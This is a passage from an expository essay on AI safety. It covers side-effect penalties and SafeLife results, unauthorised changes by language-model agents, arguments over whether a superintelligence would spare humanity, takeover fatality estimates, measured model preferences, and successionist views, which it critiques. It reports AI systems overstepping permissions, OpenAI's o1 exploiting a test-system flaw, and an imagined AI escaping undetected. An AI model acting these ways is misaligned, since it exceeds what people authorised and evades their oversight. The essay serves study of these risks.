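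In the six-square room, the three auxiliary goals might be to stand at the bottom left with the vase intact, to stand there with it broken, and to stand at the top right with the vase in either state. If each goal is worth 1 when the robot can still achieve it and 0 when it can't, breaking the vase changes the values from 1, 1, 1 to 0, 1, 1. The penalty is therefore 1/3 before multiplying by λ.

The auxiliary goals don't need to involve vases. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and five were enough in small grid-worlds, including a box-pushing puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) in which a careless push gets the box stuck in a corner. Their explanation is that destroying something tends to interfere with many goals at once, probably including the one the designers should have specified.

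The penalty applies to gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to pursue goals. Penalising only losses wouldn't discourage a robot from disabling its off-switch, because doing so makes it better able to pursue almost any goal. But penalising gains also makes it harder for the agent to bring about changes that people want.

Both measures depend on what the agent can still do, not on what still exists. In the simplest version of relative reachability, an agent that can make a perfect replacement for a vase gets no penalty for smashing the original. A household robot can't do that, but a superintelligence with good enough records might be able to rebuild a forest, and clearing the forest would then count as reversible. The penalty for the same act could therefore shrink as the agent becomes more capable. Other versions count a state as less reachable if it takes longer to reach, which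 helps only if rebuilding is slow. Even if the forest were rebuilt, anyone who cared about the original, as Cohen thought people have reason to, would have lost it.

### SafeLife: building without destroying

By 2019, these methods had worked only in tiny worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's grid of living and dead cells. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. Small changes can therefore spread unpredictably.

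An agent walks around this grid, adding and removing living cells. In building tasks, it earns three points for each living cell it creates in marked squares. In clearing tasks, it earns one point for each red cell it removes. The grid also contains green patterns, often fragile, that don't affect the agent's reward. An agent can therefore succeed at building new patterns whether or not the old ones survive, which makes SafeLife a small-scale test of both growth and retention.

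Wainwright and Eckersley scored side effects by comparing the green cells after each run with those that would have existed if the agent had done nothing. A score of 0 means no disturbance. They trained the agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. They then tested them ten times on each of 100 levels per task. Some agents also received a penalty λ for every cell that differed from its starting state.

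| Task | Penalty λ | Share of task done | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Building | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Building | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Clearing | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Clearing | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Clearing | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

*Averages from Wainwright and Eckersley for levels without random elements. Damage is a fraction of the maximum possible.*

Early in training, side effects fell by 30 to 50 per cent as the agents learned to concentrate on their task. After that, they became more skilful without becoming any safer. The experiment was small, but it is direct evidence that competence at building doesn't by itself protect what already exists.

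The penalty did worst on levels with spawners, which keep producing random yellow cells. Every new cell counted as a departure from the starting state, so the agents had a reason to stop the spawners. In the clearing task, a penalty of 0.5 raised the disturbance to yellow patterns from 0.09, about what chance alone would produce, to 0.91. The agents resembled Grace's imagined AI, which keeps everything as it is by crushing every attempt at improvement. An AI that tried to preserve a living language this way might stop people from inventing words.

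Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks, using a single auxiliary goal. An agent first wandered at random while a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number high.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easy | Slightly higher | 28% |
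| Clearing, easy | About the same | About 75% |
| Building, more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Building, with spawners | 111% | 39% |

*Results from Turner and colleagues, relative to an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.*

The last row is the most encouraging, because agents trained with a simple penalty on changed cells usually earned no reward on that task. But Turner and colleagues' agents still did a lot of damage, and in the main comparison they were tested on the levels they had trained on. When the researchers made their penalty much stronger, the agent stopped moving. These were small networks learning a simple game, so the results are evidence about the penalties, not about how today's AI systems behave.

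### What an intact vase reveals

A penalty on all side effects also discourages welcome ones. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried to infer which existing things people care about. If someone has lived in a room for a long time and a vase in the middle is still intact, they have probably been walking round it. AIhub's *learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards. A visitor knows not to knock it over because someone must have built it, and so must have cared about it.

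The method treats the present state, s₀, as the result of a person, Alice, pursuing unknown preferences θ for some time. For each candidate θ, the robot considers every past that could have led to s₀ and adds up their probabilities:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past, s₀ | θ), summed over all possible pasts

It assumes that Alice usually, but not always, chooses actions that serve her preferences. It then picks the θ that makes s₀ most likely, allowing for any prior beliefs about θ, and combines that θ with its instructions.

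Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Alice would have a 10 per cent chance of breaking the vase each day if she didn't care about it, and a 1 per cent chance if she did. The probability that the vase is still intact after 30 days is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, if she doesn't care and 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent, if she does. A robot that began by thinking the two equally likely, and finds the vase intact after 30 days, should be about 95 per cent confident that Alice cares. If the vase were in a corner she never visited, it would survive either way, and the robot would learn nothing about whether she cares.

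The inference worked in several small grid-worlds. In one, a toy train ran round a track that the robot had to cross. A robot penalized for any change broke the train at once, because a broken train stays in one place. Shah and colleagues' robot avoided both the train and the vase. In another grid-world, it saw apples in a basket beside some trees and began picking more without being told to, which might be unwelcome if Alice had asked for something else. When the vase stood far from any path Alice would have taken, the robot broke it. Making the robot less certain about where Alice had started fixed this, because it then considered pasts in which she might have broken the vase.

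These robots had exact models of their worlds and lists of the features that might matter. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed those assumptions by training neural networks to reconstruct what must have happened earlier. The algorithm could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot of the robot using it.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge a deeper limit. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but they didn't put it there, so the method wouldn't infer that they want it. The same problem could affect old forests, or a language that survived mainly because nobody had built a road to its speakers. The method could also infer preferences that people don't have. A slum may persist for decades because its residents lack the money or power to change it, even though almost all of them want something better. A robot that treated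 the whole city as a single person with the means to change it could conclude that this person likes slums.

### Unrequested changes by language-model agents

Language models can now send emails, edit files and change calendars, which gives them many opportunities to cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often they make changes that nobody authorised. For example, a model asked to reply to a customer about an outage might also comment on the internal ticket. Researchers at Macao Polytechnic University and elsewhere gave 11 models 201 office tasks, each with a list of permitted changes, and a program checked every change against that list.

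The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of runs, ranging from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Many of these cases involved ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there were two. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking 38.8 per cent of the time. When the request was clear and the model completed it, the rate of unauthorised changes was 4.1 per cent. The test counts all breaches of permission equally, regardless of harm, so an unnecessary comment counts as much as an email to the wrong customer.

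Three models committed 52 to 71 per cent fewer breaches when told to confirm changes before making them, but their task completion rates also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. SafeLife's penalties involved a similar trade-off.

Other tests cover more serious damage. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) looks for unsafe actions by computer-operating agents given harmless instructions, and *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) covers harm by coding agents, such as deleting unrelated files. Few studies have applied the earlier penalties to language models, though Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to let weaker models restrain a stronger one. None of these studies tests whether AI agents preserve anything as large or as hard to define as a culture.

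### When a whole society changes

Doing nothing is usually a reasonable baseline for one robot in a room, but it makes less sense once people depend on the machines. Amodei and colleagues observe that a robot carrying a heavy box may do harm by suddenly stopping, and Wainwright and Eckersley warn that a self-driving car might calculate that the least disruptive option is to stop steering. If AI ran a city's hospitals and water supply, doing nothing could kill people, and almost any action would look good compared with that baseline.

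Every choice of baseline involves a judgement about history, and none is neutral between people who want change and people who don't. Using today's world as the baseline would count the end of a disease or a dictatorship as damage. Using the world as it would have been without AI means predicting decades of politics and invention, and many languages would be disappearing in that world too.

Some losses also matter more than others, but relative reachability gives every state the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning better weights from human feedback, which seems workable for a household robot. For a whole society, choosing the weights would mean deciding how much a dialect matters compared with a railway, and the designers had hoped to avoid much of this kind of judgment.

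A penalty on each agent can also miss damage that many agents do together. Suppose a thousand companies each run an AI that serves customers only in a national language, causing a local language to die out. If any one company had switched off its system, the language would still have died, so no system is penalized for the loss. The same problem arises with gradual disempowerment, the worry that people could lose control of their society through many small handovers to AI. A joint penalty on all the systems could cover the loss, but somebody would need the power to impose it on every company.

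## 2023 to 2026: would a superintelligence keep humanity for its own reasons?

Designers would have less need for side-effect penalties if a superintelligence had its own reasons to leave people alone. Writers have proposed three such reasons. It might find humanity interesting, need humanity as a source of information, or gain so little by removing us that even a faint reluctance would stop it. The first two would give humanity instrumental value, or value as a means to something else. If any of the three holds, people could survive even if nobody had managed to give the AI human values.

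### A reward for finding patterns

Schmidhuber's drive to find patterns has a precise definition, which he called compression progress. The machine keeps a record h of everything it has observed and looks for regularities that let it store the record in fewer bits. If it needs C_old(h) bits before it learns something and C_new(h) bits afterwards, then

reward = C_old(h) − C_new(h)

The machine gets no reward for noise, which has no regularities that would shorten it, or for a familiar tune, whose regularities it has already found. It is rewarded only for patterns it is just learning to see, and Schmidhuber thought this explained much of science, art and humour. According to *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he believed that an AI with a taste for simplicity would come to love humans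 because they are so good at simplifying things.

By 2011 Yudkowsky had answered that a superintelligence could get far more of this reward from a box that encrypts dull data. Suppose the box writes out a billion zeros, scrambles them with a secret 256-bit key and shows the AI the result. Without the key, the result looks like noise, so the AI needs about a billion bits to store it. Once the box reveals the key, the AI can store the same data as a short program plus 256 bits, which earns it a reward of nearly a billion. The box then starts again with a new key.

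Human writing yields much less reward for the effort than encrypting boxes do. Entrants in the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress a billion bytes of English Wikipedia, had got it down to about 111 million bytes by 2024. Cutting another 1 per cent would take a lot of ingenuity and yield a reward of about 9 million bits. A designer could forbid encrypting boxes, but would then have to anticipate every other easy source of the same reward. The formula also rewards learning a pattern, not keeping it around. Even if an AI used no such shortcuts, human culture would yield less reward as the AI came to understand it, so the AI would have less reason to keep it.

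### Musk's curious AI

In July 2023, when he presented his company xAI, Elon Musk gave the best-known version of the argument that a superintelligence would find humanity interesting enough to keep. According to *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (Shin, 2023), he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity". He thought all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than humanity.

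Earlier that year Musk had compared our future position to that of chimpanzees. People could hunt down every chimpanzee, he said, but we don't, because we are glad they exist and try to protect their habitats. The example is not very reassuring, since perhaps 200,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees remain in the wild, down from about a million a century ago. Human curiosity has also harmed them. For decades scientists infected captive chimpanzees with hepatitis viruses, because the animals resemble us closely enough for the results to be informative. The main American funder of medical research stopped supporting such work only in 2015, after a review had found most of it unnecessary and campaigners had argued on the animals' behalf. Musk doesn't always sound confident about our prospects, and in a 2026 post he likened humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then hands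 over to the main one.

Scott Alexander replied to the xAI plan within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He sympathised with one of Musk's motives, to avoid programming any one group's morality into an AI. But he pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies rarely benefit. He argued that a curious AI might find misery as interesting as happiness, and make half of humanity miserable and the other half happy so that one half could serve as a control group. It might also lose interest in humans once it had learned enough about them. Scientists have occasionally set up colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then returned to other experiments once they found out.

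Alexander expected a curious superintelligence to scan everyone, destroy their bodies because they were inconvenient, and run simulations, most of them crude. He added that random noise is more complex than humans by some formal definitions, so an AI built on one of those might replace us with noise. Kolmogorov complexity is one such definition. An AI rewarded for compression progress would gain nothing from noise, but the encrypting box would do the same damage.

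He also doubted that anyone could install the right kind of curiosity. Developers reward behaviour that looks curious, but several different goals would produce that behaviour. An AI that was curious only about existing objects would pass the same tests, and might later forbid people to have children, because those children don't exist yet and would complicate things. He preferred an AI that follows orders, since its owner could tell it to be curious and later tell it to stop.

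A mind that started with curiosity might not keep it. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, also on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could decide what to investigate by calculating the value of information. For example, an AI that wants only titanium cubes might have to choose between mining a site that certainly holds 100 tonnes of titanium and one that is equally likely to hold 160 tonnes or none. Without more information, it picks the first. If it surveyed the second site beforehand, it would get 160 tonnes half the time and 100 the other half, an average of 130. The survey is therefore worth up to 30 tonnes, and the AI can work that out without enjoying discovery. It would study a folk song only if the information were likely to help it get more titanium. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that every AI will work this way, but they think it likely because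 a drive that also wastes time on useless puzzles is less efficient.

### Humanity as data

*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that humanity would be useful to almost any superintelligence, curious or not. It treats learning as compression, in the way that a language model's weights are a compressed version of the internet. A mind with a better compressed model of the world predicts more accurately, and so gets more of whatever it wants. To improve that model, it needs data with patterns the model doesn't already contain.

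The essay claims that simulations can't supply these, because a simulation only works out what follows from what the mind already knows, as when a chess program plays against itself. New patterns have to come from outside, and most of what is outside is empty space, stars and balls of gas. Earth's life and civilisation are the richest known source of them, which the essay calls "the Potosí mine of pure complexity". A paperclip maximiser might one day meet a rival from elsewhere in the universe, such as a screwdriver maximiser. The paperclip maximiser can't tell in advance which human pattern would help it win, so it has a reason to keep them all.

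The essay's claim about simulation is right for Kolmogorov complexity, since the output of a short program adds almost nothing to the shortest description of what a mind knows. But a mind with limited computing time can learn a great deal by working out consequences. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and games against itself, then beat one of the strongest chess programs in the world. What it gained is closer to Bennett's logical depth. The essay's argument about history is stronger. Basque grammar depends on so many accidents that no simulation run from general principles would arrive at it, so human culture does hold information that an AI could get nowhere else. But the argument also requires that information to help an AI make paperclips, and it is hard to see how Basque grammar would.

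The essay also predicts that the AI would interfere with us as little as possible, because interference would contaminate the data, much as one language model's output contaminates the training of the next. Once it had secured its own survival, the AI would keep quiet, leave, and expand through the rest of the universe while sparing Earth and its surroundings. People might never learn that it had escaped. As evidence that intelligent beings move toward non-interference, the essay cites the environmental movement, the protection of isolated islanders and the sterilising of Mars probes, though the overall conservation record is much more mixed.

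This prediction is less well supported than the claim that an AI would keep us in some form. An observer who never intervenes often can't tell a cause from a coincidence, which is why biologists who watch wild mice also keep mice in laboratories. A mind that wanted to find every pattern in human behaviour would have a reason to leave some people alone and experiment on others.

Leaving everyone alone could also endanger the AI, and the essay ranks the AI's survival above complexity. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares points out that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and argues that an AI would find it easier to take us apart than to defend itself against whatever we made next. A commenter replied that even several superintelligent police for every human would use few resources compared with keeping the humans fed. That may well be right, but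 people guarded that closely would be a managed population and would hardly provide uncontaminated data.

One reader of the complexity essay asked how likely it was that happy, undisturbed humans were the best possible arrangement of molecules for producing novelty. An AI might do better with people forced to toil in "creativity salt mines", a more compliant species, or a carefully designed chaotic device. The author answered that interference spoils the data and that simulated complexity is worth less than real complexity. But a chaotic device can be real, such as a tank of turbulent water. The comparison with Potosí, a silver mine in what is now Bolivia, doesn't help the essay either. The Spanish sent forced labourers there, many of whom died, and the mine's output fell as the richest ore ran out.

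### The best use of the same resources

The reader's question applies to any goal that isn't about humans. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of an AI that loves symmetry, because "truth" and "beauty" sound too pleasant to think about clearly. Humans are symmetrical and make many symmetrical things, such as car wheels, but an AI could rearrange the same atoms into more symmetrical things. If its idea of symmetry happened to favour humans, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the copies using few resources. Farmers who wanted eggs and meat did something similar to chickens. They bred hens that lay faster and packed them into cages, and they bred meat birds, some of which grow breasts so heavy that they can't walk.

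A little algebra gives the condition for keeping something that already exists. Suppose it occupies r units of a scarce resource and yields v of whatever the AI wants for each unit. The best alternative use of those resources would yield w per unit, after a one-off conversion cost of c. An AI that cares only about the total will keep the existing structure only if

v × r ≥ w × r − c, or equivalently v ≥ w − c/r

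Suppose an AI's goal is to make discoveries. Humanity occupies 100 units and would yield 5 discoveries per unit over the period the AI plans for. Purpose-built experiments would yield 8 per unit, but converting the Earth would reduce the total by the equivalent of 200 discoveries.

| What the AI does | Calculation | Discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves people alone | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| Replaces them with experiments | 100 × 8 − 200 | 600 |
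| Confines them to 20 units, where they yield 400, and experiments on the rest | 400 + 80 × 8 − 200 | 840 |
| Stores a record on 1 unit, which yields 450, and experiments on the rest | 450 + 99 × 8 − 200 | 1,042 |

*An illustration with made-up quantities.*

In this example, the AI gets 90 per cent of humanity's contribution from a record that takes up 1 per cent of the room. "The best alternative" therefore has to include every way of keeping us that uses fewer resources. Free people would have to be worth more to the AI than their archive and the experiments, and here they would be only if conversion meant giving up more than 742 discoveries.

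Such a record might be very small. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its cells. Nobody knows how many bits it would take to describe each connection, but if 10 were enough, a record of the brains of everyone now alive would take about 8 × 10²⁴ bits. In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski reported storing data in DNA at 215 million gigabytes per gram. At that density the record would weigh about 5 tonnes, while the people it described weigh about 390 million tonnes. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page by Yudkowsky and Soares, makes the same point about an AI that valued its own history. Such an AI might be content with preserved brains or a file of where our atoms used to be.

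An archive would be less useful to an AI that wanted people's future ideas. Such an AI would need living specimens, or simulations good enough to replace them, but it would not need eight billion people running their own affairs.

The condition no longer threatens us if the AI already has more resources than it can use. The best alternative use of our 100 units then yields nothing, and leaving people alone gives 500 discoveries, compared with 250 for converting the Earth and keeping the record. An AI with modest goals might be in that position. Yudkowsky doubts that developers would stop at such an AI. He says that if OpenAI built one that ran off to live in the woods with a solar panel, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another.

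Some egg farms have improved conditions because people who cared about the chickens pressured the farms. The same could happen to us if an AI, or someone with power over it, cared about people directly. But then our protection would come from concern for people, not from a love of symmetry, truth or data.

### A billionth of the sunlight

An AI that could put our resources to better use might still gain very little by taking them. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development go further and say that the solar system is so big that superintelligences will simply leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky's 2024 reply, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, imagines one that surrounds the Sun with a shell of collectors to capture its energy. To keep Earth lit, it would have to leave a hole. Seen from the Sun, a planet of radius R at distance d covers this share of the sky:

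πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The sunlight that reaches Earth is less than half a billionth of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to spare it with asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire then worth about $170 billion, for $77, roughly the same share of his wealth. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send it to you. Commenters objected that Arnault has given something like $100 million to charity and supported the rebuilding of Notre-Dame. The comparison still supports Yudkowsky's narrow claim that being able to afford something isn't a reason to pay for it, since Arnault paid for things he cared about.

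Yudkowsky also doubts that we could pay for the sunlight. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more efficiently. In his example, each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. The efficient country needs 26 hours of work on its own and 25 with trade, while the other needs 50 and 45. But the calculation assumes that both countries go on existing, and it leaves out whether the efficient one would gain more by taking the other's land. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but many went to the glue factory because their work no longer covered the cost of their hay.

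Soares argues that complete indifference would be enough to kill us. An AI that enclosed the Sun without considering Earth would let the planet freeze. Plants and animals are also fuel, and an AI could burn them as well as using the Sun. He notes that the horses that remain are mostly there because some people like them.

### How little kindness would be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted much of this in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* but disputed the premise of complete indifference. He put the AI's gain from killing everyone at between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of that gain would come from not having to keep Earth habitable while it grew, which he guessed would save it about a month. The gain is so small that even a tiny preference for or against people would decide whether the AI killed them. Humans routinely have preferences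 of that size. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on the environment, on strangers and on respect for gods they don't believe in. He saw no good reason to be sure that an AI would lack any such concern for the civilisation that made it.

Christiano still thought an AI takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people. He worried mainly about wars between AIs, in which a few days' lead could be decisive, about weak AIs that kill people to win or keep power, and about AIs with a specific goal incompatible with our survival.

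Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reaches similar figures with a longer calculation in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized power. He gives an 85 per cent chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that such a motive would fail. It could fail if the AIs were too impatient to accept a delay, were racing one another, or never acted on so small a priority. The chance that a slight motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70 per cent. He then adjusts for the possibility of stronger motives and adds other causes of death.

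| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth that makes Earth uninhabitable | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% die on average, unless growth has already killed everyone |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically altered | 4% | 8% chance of mass deaths |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% die on average |

*Greenblatt's estimates, assuming that misaligned AIs have taken power.*

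Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and the result depends heavily on the 85 per cent chance they give to AIs caring at least a little. One reader who followed the same reasoning couldn't put that chance above 10 to 15 per cent, and no experiment has settled which estimate is closer. If the rest of the calculation stays the same, the reader's estimate cuts the result from 70 per cent to between 8 and 12 per cent.

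The amount of kindness needed to spare humanity also depends on what else the AI wants. Suppose sparing Earth means giving up one galaxy out of a billion. If the AI's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the number of galaxies it controls, it loses ln(10⁹) − ln(10⁹ − 1), about a billionth of a unit, and almost any concern for people outweighs that. But if each galaxy is worth as much to it as the last, a slight preference for humanity's survival is not enough, because the AI would have to prefer it to a galaxy full of whatever else it wants.

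An AI with only a slight motive to keep humanity would tend to choose the form of survival that took the fewest resources. Yudkowsky notes that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Greenblatt thinks an AI might boil the oceans while keeping people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software for perhaps a trillionth of its resources. He counts a scan as death unless the person would accept it on reflection. Soares finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. He expects it to build an improved imitation, much as people who set out to preserve nature might also want to end the suffering of wild animals, and so produce something rather different from nature.

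An AI's motive to keep humans alive could come from other agents. It might meet aliens who would pay for living humans, or who sympathize with humans and whom it would not want to offend. It might also take part in acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate each do what the other wants because each expects the other to reason the same way. Greenblatt counts both among his reasons for expecting a small motive. Yudkowsky and Soares call a sale to aliens the most plausible story they know in which people go on living. In that story, though, the AI would sell a record of Earth, and the buyers might run copies of the recorded humans in a zoo.

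### Preferences of current models

Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems in Brussels, thinks much of this debate wrongly treats AI like a living thing. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that living things compete for resources because they have to stay alive, whereas language models produce answers for people and get their goals from prompts. The models also absorb human values from the text they learn from, so in his view the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them.

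If he is right about the text, some kindness comes with the training, which would support Christiano. But a system without drives of its own could still do harm, because a goal in a prompt can have much the same effect as a drive. Yudkowsky describes a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 had to break into a machine that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the surrounding test system, used it to start a fresh copy of the machine and made it print the answer.

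The complexity-preservation essay suggested checking whether AI models show any preference for complexity. Researchers have come closer to testing concern for people. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500, and made them pick one from each pair. They repeated each question with the order reversed. Then they fitted a utility to every outcome, with an average μ and a spread σ, so that the chance of a model picking x over y was

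P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ is the standard bell-curve function that turns a difference into a probability. The larger the model, the better one set of utilities predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples went round in a circle, with x over y, y over z and z over x.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives, N, in each outcome and fitted a curve of the form U = a × ln N + b for each group of people. If a = 1 for two groups and b is 2.3 higher for the first, one life from the first group is worth about ten from the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this measure, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, though it may deny such preferences when asked directly.

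Later work suggests that the exact numbers depend on the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, similar choices within tasks such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The models ranked broad kinds of outcome in much the same order across tasks. But their exchange rates, including those between lives in different regions, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5 from one task to another. A change of that size would turn a rate of ten lives for one into four for one or twenty-five for one. The changes were largest in choices about harm, self-preservation and fairness between groups, which matter most here.

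It is also unclear how far these preferences guide what models do. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a Boston museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time. These answers only show what the models say they would do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether outcomes that models rank highly, such as saving 60 people, would work as incentives. Judges compared the quality of the work that models produced for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes, without knowing which was which, and the main comparison did not detect a difference.

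These studies suggest that current models, trained on human writing, tend to choose outcomes in which people live. This is modest evidence against complete indifference in such systems. But a chatbot gives up nothing by picking the option that saves 60 people, whereas Christiano and Soares disagree about whether a far more capable mind would give up even a billionth of its resources for people who had nothing to offer it.

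## 2022 to 2026: should a more complex successor replace humanity?

Successionists would not mind if a superintelligence had no reason to keep us. They believe AI should, or may rightly, replace humanity as the main force shaping the future. Moravec defended an early version of this view, and several researchers and entrepreneurs have defended others since 2022. They disagree about whether the successor's complexity, intelligence or consciousness would make the replacement good, and some say only that nobody can prevent it.

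### The thermodynamic argument

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement for developing AI and other technology as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who used to post anonymously as Beff Jezos, helped to start it in 2022. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, quotes the main argument from Verdon's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Verdon writes that life arose because matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings in ways that help it persist and copy itself. He concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into more entropy. He wants people to help this process along, and he doesn't mind whether it continues in living things or in machines. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist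 Sigal Samuel quotes him as writing that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

Verdon cites the physicist Jeremy England, who built on a formula that Gavin Crooks had derived in the 1990s. Take a microscopic system in surroundings at temperature T, and suppose that some change in it releases heat Q. Then

P(change) / P(exact reversal) = e^(Q/kT)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A change that releases 10 kT of heat is therefore about 22,000 times as likely as its exact reversal. This helps to explain why a bacterium that has divided doesn't merge back into one.

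But the formula compares a change with its own reversal, and Verdon needs to compare one future with another. When England made that kind of comparison in 2015, he had to add terms for the energy of each outcome and for how easily the system could reach it, and those terms can matter more than the heat. So the physics doesn't show that the universe favours data centres over forests, since both capture energy and give off heat.

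It is also unclear why anyone should want more entropy. A forest fire turns free energy into heat much faster than the trees did. Verdon could answer that living things last longer and so produce more entropy in the end. Even then, Bostrom's economy without conscious members would score highly on his measure, provided it used enough energy. In his *Notes*, he tells readers not to worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligences because conscious ones will outcompete them, but nobody knows whether that is true. And if capturing energy were all that mattered, zombies that did it well would be no cause for worry. Officially, e/acc's moral case rests on the growth of energy use, but Verdon seems to be relying on consciousness too.

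### From what happens to what should happen

David Hume complained in 1740 that moral writers move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. Verdon's argument makes this kind of step. Iron tends to rust, but people don't think this gives them a duty to make it rust. The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, said in 1893 that ethical progress depends on combating the "cosmic process" instead of imitating it.

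The best defence of Verdon supplies the missing premise. Suppose that life and intelligence are good, and that they last only if they keep finding new sources of energy and new places to live. A civilisation that stays on one planet will sooner or later meet an asteroid it can't deflect, or a rival that kept growing. Then anyone who cares about life has a reason to promote growth. This argument is valid, and many people would accept its first premise. But the reason to promote growth is now that life is good, and the physics only helps explain how to keep it going. Growth that killed everyone would defeat that reason, unless whatever replaced us was good in the same way. So the defence still depends on what makes a successor valuable.

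Others argue that the AI revolution is inevitable. Matthew Barnett, whose argument about GPT-4 and human values came up earlier, wrote with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to start it. If the outcome is fixed, helping it is as pointless as resisting it. If people can change even just the date, they can probably change some of the details too, because a technology that arrives ten years later will arrive under different laws and after more progress in safety research. Verdon could add that societies that refuse to grow will lose out to those that grow, which turns Bostrom's worry about competition into a recommendation.

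Musk wrote in 2014 that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but that it looked increasingly probable that they were. He has repeated the comparison several times since, but expecting to be replaced does not by itself mean welcoming it. Samuel writes that Larry Page, the Google co-founder, accused Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over.

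### Sutton, Faggella and Bach

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that succession was inevitable. He gave four reasons:

1. No single authority decides for all of humanity.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain the most resources and power.

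The fourth claim is the weakest, at least within one species, since the most intelligent people seldom run countries. It fits the record better between species. The first claim is the coordination problem that led Bostrom to recommend a singleton. Sutton assumes this problem is permanent.

Sutton also thinks succession would be good. In a 2023 talk he asked why anyone would want beings greater than ourselves to stay subservient, and he has compared AIs to children, whom parents guide but don't control. His moral case therefore depends mainly on AIs' greater intelligence, with inevitability as a reason not to resist. But if the orthogonality thesis is true, "greater" has to mean more than cleverer, and Sutton hasn't explained in detail what else it means. His comparison with children also has the same weakness as Moravec's.

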